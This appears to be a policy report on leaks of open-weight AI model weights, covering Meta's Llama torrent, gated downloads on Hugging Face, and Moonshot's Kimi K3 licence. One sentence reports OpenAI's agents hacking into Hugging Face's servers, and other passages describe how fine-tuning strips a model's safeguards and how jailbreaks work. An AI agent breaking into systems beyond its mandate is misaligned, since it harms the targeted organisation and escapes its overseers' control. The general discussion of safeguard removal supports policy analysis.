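# Licence gating and tamper-resistant inference as responses to leakage of open-weight models

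## What leakage means for open-weight models, and what the two responses promise

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A person with the weights and enough computing hardware can run, alter and share the model without asking its developer. Leakage means weights reaching people or uses that the developer did not authorise. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed two responses to keep some control. Licence gating requires permission to download, use or operate a model. Tamper-resistant inference runs the model where the person holding the machine cannot read the weights or change the computation.

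Most releases of these models, though often called "open source", leave out the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. But the weights are what matter for control. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year, as cited by Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A release now therefore makes fairly strong capabilities impossible to recall.

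### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A toy spam filter has the same parts as a large model. Suppose it gives each email a score:

score = 2 × (number of times "prize" appears) − 1.5 × (number of times "meeting" appears) − 1

The filter sends any email that scores above zero to the junk folder. The numbers 2, −1.5 and −1 are the weights. In training, a program started with arbitrary weights and adjusted them, over thousands of emails that people had already sorted, until the scores separated spam from the rest. Inference means using the finished formula. An email with "prize" twice and "meeting" once scores 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it goes to the junk folder.

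A company that runs prize draws would find this filter useless, so it fine-tunes the filter, which means training it a little further on the company's own mail. The weight on "prize" falls from 2 to 0.5, so the same email now scores 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 and gets through.

Large language models have billions of weights or more and a far more complicated formula, but the relations are the same. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in a 2024 report on open weights that customising a trained model takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. A model's trained refusals come from the same weights as its useful abilities, so someone who can fine-tune the model can usually remove its safeguards.

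### Three kinds of leakage

The simplest kind of leakage is theft. A company keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers, and an intruder or disloyal employee copies the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025, although hackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. Thefts could have gone unreported, since neither thief nor victim has much reason to announce one. RAND, the US research institute, studied how to protect weights from a range of attackers and found 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the study.

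Weights can also leak from a restricted release when someone the developer has approved, such as an academic researcher, passes the file to somebody else. This happened with Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Even properly checking every applicant can't rule this out, because the developer can't control what a recipient does with the file.

In the remaining kind of leakage, the developer publishes the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, and someone ignores the licence. "Leakage" is an odd word for this, because the developer gave the file away on purpose and only the use is unauthorised. The word is still useful because the developer ends up in much the same position as after a theft, with its model running somewhere it can't see, for a purpose it forbade. The remedies differ, however, because stronger security on the developer's servers, which helps against theft, does nothing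 about people who already hold a copy lawfully.

Such use is common. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that a search for "abliterated" (a model whose refusals someone has removed) returns more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That figure counts listings and is only weak evidence of harm. Some licences also allow any modification, so an abliterated model does not necessarily breach its licence.

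Distillation means sending a model many questions and training a different model on the answers. The weights never move, so it is not leakage in the sense used here. Politicians sometimes treat it as leakage, and two senior US officials called it "stealing" in July 2026, as Transformer reported in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Distillation still limits what any lock around the weights can achieve, because a sealed model has to answer questions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose sealed hardware for weights in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, and list extraction through the outputs as a problem their proposal leaves open.

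### Why a release cannot be undone

A model's weights are stored as a file. At one byte per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes, and an ordinary portable drive can hold several copies. Each copy is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to make, and copying does not alert the developer.

Zhang, following earlier work, lists what sets downloadable weights apart: wider access, more scope for customising, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor and moderate use. The benefits and drawbacks both arise because users have their own copy of the weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to an outside company, but someone planning an attack has the same privacy.

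When a model runs on a private computer, its developer loses the ability to monitor how it is used. CBS News describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do so because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to patch or recall every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the old copies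 would have kept working. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the downstream developers who choose to install it. Removing the model from Hugging Face would not have retrieved the copies already downloaded. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, which lets users share pieces of a file directly with each other, so there is no central server to switch off.

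Once people have a model's weights, no one can take them back, but use at scale is easier to disrupt because the largest models need data-centre hardware that most people have to rent. NTIA therefore thought that legal means such as takedown requests would work better on large, heavily used models than on small ones. This advantage may not last. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes capabilities that once required a cloud data centre moving into compressed models that run on consumer machines.

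This makes the decisions before release the most important ones. Z.AI, for example, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API (an online interface that returns the model's answers while the weights stay on the server), and published the full weights last. It could have stopped or reversed course at any point before that last step.

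### The two responses

Licence gating comes in three forms. The simplest is a contract, in which a user accepts terms on use and redistribution to download the weights. If the user breaks the terms, the developer can complain, withdraw the permission or sue. NTIA warned that these terms can be hard to enforce. The developer must find out about the breach, identify the person responsible and have some means of reaching them. Tse and colleagues also note that use restrictions do not reliably survive when someone modifies a model and uploads the result.

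A government can also act as the gate by making it unlawful to export, publish or operate certain weights without its licence. This adds investigators and criminal penalties to the developer's private remedies, and it can bind people who never signed a contract. Like a contract, however, the law works by deterring people, and an illegal copy still runs as well as a legal one.

With a technical key, the developer distributes the weights encrypted, scrambled or incomplete, so that they produce sensible answers only when an authorised key or chip is present. Tse and colleagues consider encrypted parameters and keys managed on the graphics processor promising in concept, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model. Casper and colleagues do not count hardware-locked or encrypted releases as open-weight in the traditional sense, because users cannot run the full model independently,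 and they treat such schemes as possible stages on the way to an open release. That seems right, and it means that a working key also removes some of what people wanted from open weights.

Tamper-resistant inference uses the hardware that runs the model to protect its weights. Its commercial form, confidential computing, runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running, which the developer can check before sending the key that decrypts the weights. Gekker and colleagues want to go further, with a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed device. Any existing device is at best tamper-resistant, though engineers sometimes call such hardware "tamper-proof".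 A separate line of research produces tamper-resistant weights, which are hard to retrain for harmful purposes even for someone who has them unencrypted.

Restrictions on models can hinder honest users. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering as an attack and blocked them, so the company used open-weight models to help investigate. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued partly that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

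### The usable-form difficulty

The owner of the spam filter can encrypt the number 2 when storing it and sending it. But the computer that scores an email has to multiply by 2, so it must hold the unencrypted number while it does the calculation. The same is true of a model with a trillion weights. Gekker and colleagues say that guarding a system's perimeter is insufficient because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them.

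A model must be in usable form wherever it runs, so its protection depends on who controls the machine. The developer controls its own servers, and a thief has to break into them. On a rented server, the cloud company also has some control. On a customer's computer, the customer is in control, and a key by itself gives little protection, because a customer who unlocks the weights once for a legitimate purpose can save the unlocked version. *Tessera* (2026) shows that the holder of a small device can read unprotected weights out of its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to put part of the customer's processor beyond the customer's control. The developer then relies on the chip maker, whose keys are used to certify the hardware, and on the hardware's ability to withstand whatever its holder does to it.

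One possible defence is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. However, Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger. Another option is to split the model, running some layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The developer then keeps control of part of the computation, but the two machines must constantly exchange data, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden layers when there are few of them.

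None of these methods helps with weights that are already public in unprotected form, because someone who has an ordinary copy of a model does not need the protected one.

### Four adversaries

A safeguard that stops one attacker may be trivial for another to defeat. Zhang argues that safety tests are hard to interpret or compare when they don't specify the attacker, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues sort them by skill and resources, from ordinary users up to actors with the means of a developer. Ansari adds the attacker's position, because a company that serves a model has different ways to attack it from a person who types questions into it. For licences and protected hardware, four types of adversary cover most cases.

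A casual user downloads a model and runs it with standard software, perhaps using a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse). This user does not change the weights, and a modest obstacle may deter them.

The skilled fine-tuner has a single well-equipped machine, publicly available tools and the knowledge to retrain a model. This person can do more harm than the equipment suggests, because anyone can use a model stripped of its safeguards once it has been uploaded. Tse and colleagues stress, in discussing better-resourced teams, that ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards if someone else has done it and shared the result. An obstacle that stops casual users therefore works only until the first capable person gets past it and publishes the modified model.

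A commercial host runs the model on its own servers and sells access. It might serve more customers than its licence allows, misreport which model it is running, or keep the weights after its contract ends. It is a technically strong adversary because it employs engineers and has full physical control of the machines. But it also has a registered address, customers and a bank account, so a contract is more likely to work against a host than against an anonymous downloader.

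A state can draw on intelligence services and chip laboratories, and it can spend years on an attack. It can steal weights, recruit an insider, or order a host within its borders to hand the weights over, and a developer's licence terms are unlikely to stop it. Gekker and colleagues say that today's confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attack by such adversaries. Ansari rates existing controls as most effective against users with few resources, and rates none as adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

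## Meta's Llama: what approving each download did and did not prevent

The simplest licence gate is an application form, and Meta used one for its first Llama model, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, people working in government or civil society, and industry research laboratories could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and it chose a noncommercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

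Recipients had to accept Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*. They could use the model only for non-commercial research, and they promised not to use it for military or nuclear purposes, surveillance or biometric processing. Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice, and any breach ended it automatically. It was unclear whether a researcher could hand the file to a colleague, because the contract let recipients distribute the software for their own non-commercial research but not pass on the licence. The contract also did not require recipients to delete the weights when the licence ended. Meta's later licence for Llama 3.1 does require deletion, though Meta can't see whether a former user has complied.

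### The leak and the takedown requests

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking access requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to a report in The Verge mirrored by thevergetoday. CyberScoop found that someone had asked Meta's researchers to add the torrent link to their GitHub page. Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would not stop its open research practices.

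That statement does not establish whether an approved researcher shared the file or someone got approval under false pretences. Stricter checks on applicants would help only in the second case.

Meta then wrote to the sites where copies and links were appearing. On 20 March a contractor sent GitHub a notice about a repository called llama-dl. In the notice, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in the model and asked GitHub to remove access and act against the account holder. The contractor also alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies in other users' accounts) infringed in the same way, so GitHub processed the notice against the whole network of 403 repositories. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced a similar request from Meta against a page on that site and invited both sides to discuss it publicly.

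One letter was an efficient way to deal with 403 repositories, and it probably made the model harder to find for people who would not look for a torrent. But the letter went out 17 days after the torrent appeared, and it could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's disks. Its legal basis was also uncertain, since people dispute whether copyright covers model weights.

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said the model was now available to anyone in the world. The misuse they cited was so far minor, mostly people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, but they worried more about future fraud and spam. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and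 what technical safeguards it had used.

### Why one defector is enough

Some arithmetic supports the senators on that last point. Suppose a developer approves n people, and each of them leaks the weights with probability p, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the file private with probability 1 − p. All n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

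1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 recipients are each 99.9% reliable, p is 0.1%. The chance that none of them leaks the file is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. One leak is enough for the file to spread because anyone who gets it can copy it again.

If better vetting halves p, each recipient's chance of leaking, to 0.05%, the overall chance of a leak with 1,000 recipients is still 39%. To get the overall chance below 5%, the developer would need recipients of whom only about one in 19,500 would leak. Shortening the list is easier. With 100 recipients and the original p of 0.1%, the overall chance is just under 10%.

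These values are illustrative, since the true p is unknown and the senators had to ask Meta for n. The assumption of independence is also too simple, because colleagues in one laboratory may share the same attitude to rules. Leaks may then cluster, which lowers the chance of any leak at all. In the extreme case where all 1,000 recipients decide as one person, that chance falls back to 0.1%. However, the chance rises if an intruder steals the file from an honest recipient, and p grows for as long as people keep their copies.

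### Two later torrents

Nine months after the Llama leak, the French developer Mistral deliberately released a model on BitTorrent. On 8 December 2023 it tweeted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent with no explanation (Willison, *Mixtral of experts*, 2023). Three days later, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) announced the model, Mixtral 8x7B, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification.

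The Llama and Mixtral torrents were equally useful to a fraudster, but a law-abiding company could build a product only on Mixtral. Meta's licence allowed only research, and someone who had taken Llama from the torrent might not have had even that permission. Meta's terms could therefore restrain anyone with a business to lose, even after the approval process had failed.

A second Llama model may have leaked in July 2024, though the evidence is weak. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that Llama 3.1 405B had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before its official release on 23 July. The blogger NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, put the download at about 764 gigabytes and guessed that the owner of a Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. The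 size is plausible, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each take 810 gigabytes. If the story is right, the leak was accidental and gave people the model about a day before Meta offered the same file to anyone who accepted its terms.

### A gated download today

Hugging Face still lets model owners require users to request access before downloading a model, and Meta does this with Llama 3.1 405B.

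1. The user creates an account, logs in and opens the model's page. On the page for Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B*, anyone can see the sizes of the files but cannot open them.
2. The user agrees to share contact information with Meta and fills in the details it asks for.
3. The user reads the licence and the acceptable use policy, ticks a box and submits the request.
4. The owner approves or rejects it. Hugging Face lets owners choose between automatic and manual approval. For Llama 2, Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to expect an approval email within one working day.
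5. The user generates an access token, a string of characters that identifies the account to the site, and gives it to the program that will fetch the model. Hugging Face's *Accessing Private/Gated Models* recommends a read-only token.
6. The site confirms that the account has permission and sends the weights, in pieces that are mostly between 3.5 and 4.6 gigabytes.

Meta's control over a copy of Llama ends when the download finishes. Meta can later withdraw its approval, but that only prevents that account from downloading the model again.

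With automatic approval, nobody reads the application, so applicants only have to fill in a form and tick a box. Manual approval can lead to refusals. In the post *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, a user at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, asked Meta to reopen a rejected application for its SAM 3 model and described the purpose as academic research on robots. The user did not mention receiving an explanation for the rejection.

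People whom Meta refuses access to Llama can often get the same weights elsewhere on the same site. The research group Nous Research uploaded a copy of *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* with Meta's licence and use policy attached but without an access form. The software company Unsloth did the same. Its copy takes up 16.1 gigabytes, about what eight billion weights need at two bytes each, so it is the complete model. Another user, rombodawg, openly named a copy *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-reuploaded*. Such copies can remain available long after a model's release. Unsloth's *llama-3-8b-Instruct*, a copy of a model from April 2024, was still online in September 2026.

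These uploads are not leaks, because the Llama 3.1 licence allows redistribution as long as the distributor includes a copy of the agreement and displays the words "Built with Llama". Meta asks for contact details on its own page, but others can distribute the same file without asking for any, so Meta's list of recipients covers only the people who requested the model from Meta.

Meta can still act against a re-uploader who breaks its terms. By May 2026 a software project called Heretic had reportedly removed all its modified Llama models after a legal notice from a firm representing Meta. The evidence for this is only a summary of a Reddit post, Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Finding offenders is hard, and Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to pick out models that break their rules from the thousands they carry.

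### Military researchers and Llama

A state institute has much less reason to comply than a software project. The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to develop ways of jamming an enemy's electronics from the air.

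Reuters called ChatBIT's base model Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta had released only the first Llama. The military use breached Meta's terms in either case, because the first Llama's licence and the use policy Meta cited in its reply both prohibited it.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because 100,000 records are "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) in a model's original training. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers got the benefit of the original training when they downloaded the weights. There is better reason for doubt in the paper, where the researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not explain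 how they had measured performance. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

Pomfret and Pang do not report how the researchers obtained the weights. They might have applied to Meta, used the torrent or found a re-upload, and stricter approval by Meta would have closed only the first route. The breach became known because the researchers published a paper. A laboratory that kept its work secret could have done the same without Meta knowing. RSIS (2025), the Singapore school of international studies, also considers the ban on military use hard to enforce once people can modify the model. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, said "No, I don't see how you can" when Reuters asked him about keeping China away from such models.

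### What approval can still do

Approving each download delays a leak, though in 2023 it gave Meta only a week. A week is enough to warn hosting sites or fix an embarrassing fault, but hardly enough to study how people might misuse a model.

Approving each download also leaves a record of recipients, so the developer can contact them about a fault or question them after a leak. The developer cannot tell from the record who leaked the file if everyone received the same one. To identify the leaker, the developer would need to give each copy its own fingerprint, a secret response planted in the model.

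The best argument for gating is that it can be one stage of a gradual release. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers widen access step by step, watch for unexpected uses, and change the safeguards or the release plan before making the weights public. Developers could use these stages to test what a malicious fine-tuner could get from the model. Few seem to run such tests before release, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release that had been tested this way, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

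Because Meta handed out the weights in the first stage, one leak in the first week meant it could no longer decide whether to widen access. The senators asked whether Meta had considered an API or a sandbox, a restricted environment in which researchers use the model on Meta's own machines. Either would have kept the weights with Meta while outsiders tested the model, much as Z.AI later did with GLM-5.3. Some research requires the weights, such as studies of how easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard, but a developer can limit them to a very small group. With 20 recipients and the same p of 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 2%.

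## Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence: what contract terms can reach

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, let anyone download the model but set conditions on what some recipients may do with it, whereas Meta tried to control who received Llama. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 through its API on 16 July 2026. On 27 July it published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on Hugging Face, in 1.56 terabytes of files.

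### What the licence requires

Moonshot AI based its licence on the MIT software licence, which is short and permissive. Anyone may run, copy, fine-tune, share or sell the model free of charge. They must keep the copyright notice with any copies and obey applicable laws. Two further conditions apply only to businesses.

The first concerns "model as a service", which means giving outsiders access to the model's answers or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, whether or not it comes from Kimi K3. The company needs this agreement before using the model for any commercial purpose, not only for hosting.

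The two exclusions cover businesses that only relay requests to models hosted by others, and finished products in which the model works only inside particular features or a "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The harness exclusion seems to fit coding assistants, but their users also control much of what goes into the model, so a lawyer could dispute whether it applies.

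The other condition requires a commercial product that uses Kimi K3 to display the model's name prominently if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The revenue threshold counts only the product's own revenue and equals $240 million a year, 12 times the hosting threshold.

Neither condition applies to internal use, where nobody outside the organisation gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities. Customers who use the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" are exempt too. Some invented cases show how the rules combine:

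| User of Kimi K3 | Needs a separate agreement | Must display "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting start-up with revenue of $4 million a year | No | No |
| The same start-up after a group with revenue of $50 million a year buys it | Yes | No |
| Photo app earning $25 million a month that uses the model to write captions | No | Yes |
| The same app, using the model through a certified partner | No | No |
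| Bank running the model for its own staff | No | No |

The hosting rule is new. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the branding duty to the MIT terms (Willison, 2026). Moonshot probably added the hosting rule because a cloud company that downloads Kimi K3 has paid nothing to train it and can undercut Moonshot's own API. The newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot has been using the rule to seek a share of those platforms' revenue.

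The licence barely addresses misuse. It includes a general duty to obey the law but has no specific terms on weapons, surveillance, fraud or sexual images. It also provides few ways to enforce its commercial terms. It gives Moonshot no right to audit a host's revenue and has no clause on ending the permission or deleting the weights.

### Other kinds of licence

Meta's Llama licence both protects revenue and restricts use. The Indian Express, comparing it with Kimi K3's licence, notes that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate agreement. All users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Llama 2's terms prohibited using the model to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to begin the names of models derived from it with "Llama".

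Responsible AI licences (RAILs) focus on misuse. They let people download and modify a model but list forbidden uses. The RAIL released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, for example, prohibits using the model to give medical advice. Apache 2.0, which Mistral chose for Mixtral, has no such list and no revenue threshold. It mainly requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence text and keep the existing notices.

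Custom terms burden honest users. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains that these licences are unfamiliar and that their use restrictions, however well meant, are hard to interpret.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Software licences rely mainly on copyright. If Moonshot holds copyright in the weights, anyone who copies them without permission infringes it, whether or not they have read the licence. The licence gives that permission, and a host that breaks its conditions may lose the permission. But US courts treat some licence terms as promises, which the owner can enforce only as a contract. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs Moonshot's permission to copy them, and the company can rely only on promises that recipients have made.

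Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright probably does not cover weights. Their first reason is that copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and the method, but a program sets the individual numbers. In the spam filter described earlier, for example, the training program set the 2 that multiplies "prize". US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

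A developer could respond by comparing weights to object code, the compiled form of a program. Courts protect object code against copying even though people can't read it, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 copies every weight exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code derives from a program that people wrote, while weights do not.

Another possible argument for copyright is that the weights are a compilation of the training data. In the United States, a creative selection of material can be copyrighted, but developers mostly scrape whatever is available and filter it automatically. Copyright may well cover the software that runs the model, but users can switch to other software that reads the same weights.

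Iveta Yuskeselieva, who writes on software licensing, is less sure that licences fail, and points out that no court has ruled software licences ineffective for weights. Yuskeselieva (2026) warns in *Beyond the source code* that companies without a valid licence are exposed to a claim of full copyright protection. Meta made such a copyright claim when it asked GitHub to remove links to Llama.

Two lawyers interviewed by TechTarget also differ. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, describes a file of weights as "basically data" with no copyrightable work in it. Fontana finds it fairly straightforward to apply permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 to models. These views can largely be reconciled, because a licence that permits nearly everything works well enough even if nobody needed the permission. But a host that needs no permission has much less reason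 to sign the agreement that Moonshot's hosting rule requires.

The Linux Foundation responded to the uncertainty with OpenMDW 1.1, a May 2026 licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users don't have to work out which of those rights exist. This suits a developer who wants to give rights away, but it can't create a right for one who wants to withhold them.

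The ruling closest to this question comes from a Chinese court. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into animated characters. It sued Yiruike, whose B612 app later offered a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in their layers highly identical, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld the judgment against Yiruike under unfair competition law, not copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The judges relied on Douyin's investment in the model and the commercial advantage it brought.

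This lets Chinese developers bring a claim against a competitor without relying on copyright or a contract. It probably gives Moonshot little recourse against a hobbyist, because the court based its reasoning on competition and business ethics. Yiruike also had no permission from Douyin, so it is unclear how a court would treat a host that breaks the terms of a model published for everyone to copy.

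Two better-known European rulings concern whether a model contains copies of other people's work, and neither settles whether the developer owns the weights. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. The UK High Court had already rejected a claim by Getty Images against Stability AI, ruling that a model is not an "infringing copy", The Decoder reports.

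### What is left if only contract applies

A contract requires agreement. Most US courts will enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, so ticking Meta's acceptance box probably creates a contract. Moonshot's licence does not ask for a signature or a tick. A cloud company whose lawyers studied the terms before it launched a service would find it hard to claim it didn't know about them, but a hobbyist who downloaded the files with a script may never have opened the licence.

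Even a valid contract may be unenforceable in the United States if it duplicates copyright protection. Contracts fall mostly under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when that happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts have followed this decision.

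A different appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted its contract claim. Two years later a California judge rejected a similar claim by the social media company X against a firm that scraped its site. The judge objected to X using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users to create a private copyright system.

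Under Henderson and Lemley's reasoning, Moonshot's hosting rule would have a fair chance of surviving preemption in courts that follow *ProCD*, because it resembles a demand for payment, which usually survives. The branding duty looks weaker, since they consider naming requirements close to control over copies, which is reserved for copyright law. Moonshot's licence contains no ban on harmful uses such as impersonating people, which they give somewhat better odds because it would protect privacy rather than a right to copy.

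The larger weakness is that a contract binds only the parties to it. Suppose someone downloads Kimi K3, deletes the licence and re-uploads the weights under an Apache 2.0 label. A hosting company with $100 million in annual revenue then uses that copy in good faith. If copyright covers the weights, the host infringes it, because the re-uploader had no power to waive Moonshot's conditions. If only contract law applies, the host has no agreement with Moonshot to breach. Moonshot may have a claim against the re-uploader, but it would have to find that person, who is unlikely to be able to pay what a large host would have owed. Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to software against later users. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps AI developers, who may have no property for the terms to attach to.

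As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms against misuse, despite obvious opportunities. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence forbids harassment. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the owners of websites that offered such images.

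One reason may be that developers have scraped websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, and would not welcome a ruling that such terms are binding. Moonshot would have a similar problem if it sued, because Anthropic and US officials accuse it of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators prohibit harmful uses directly, which would also bind people who never accepted a licence.

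### Cursor, Fireworks and Kimi K2.5

Many companies that build on an open-weight model never download it, so they never receive its licence file. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users asked about references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2.

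Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

Yuskeselieva uses the episode to trace how licence terms become less visible as a model passes between companies. Moonshot publishes the weights and a licence, which for Kimi K2.5 required large commercial users to credit the model. Fireworks hosts the weights on its servers. Cursor sends requests to those servers and uses the answers in a product with more than a million users. The terms still exist at every stage, but after Fireworks nobody receives them unless they look for them. Yuskeselieva does not judge whether Cursor met its licence obligations, and outsiders can't tell, since the private partnership may have replaced the public terms.

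The Kimi K3 licence makes it easier for companies to justify not disclosing the model underneath their products. A product that uses Kimi K3 through a certified partner is exempt from the branding duty, however large it becomes, which suggests that Moonshot values payment more than attribution. The Indian Express describes the duty as a way of making companies disclose the underlying model, but it has that effect only on companies that host the model themselves or use an uncertified host.

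A licence's label can also change when another company distributes the model. In August 2026, NVIDIA offered a trial of Kimi K3 on its site and listed the licence as a "Modified MIT License" alongside NVIDIA's own terms (NVIDIA, 2026). Moonshot had used that name for the Kimi K2 licence, which has no hosting rule. A developer who relied on the label could easily miss K3's hosting rule, the condition that matters most to a cloud company.

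### How often terms survive

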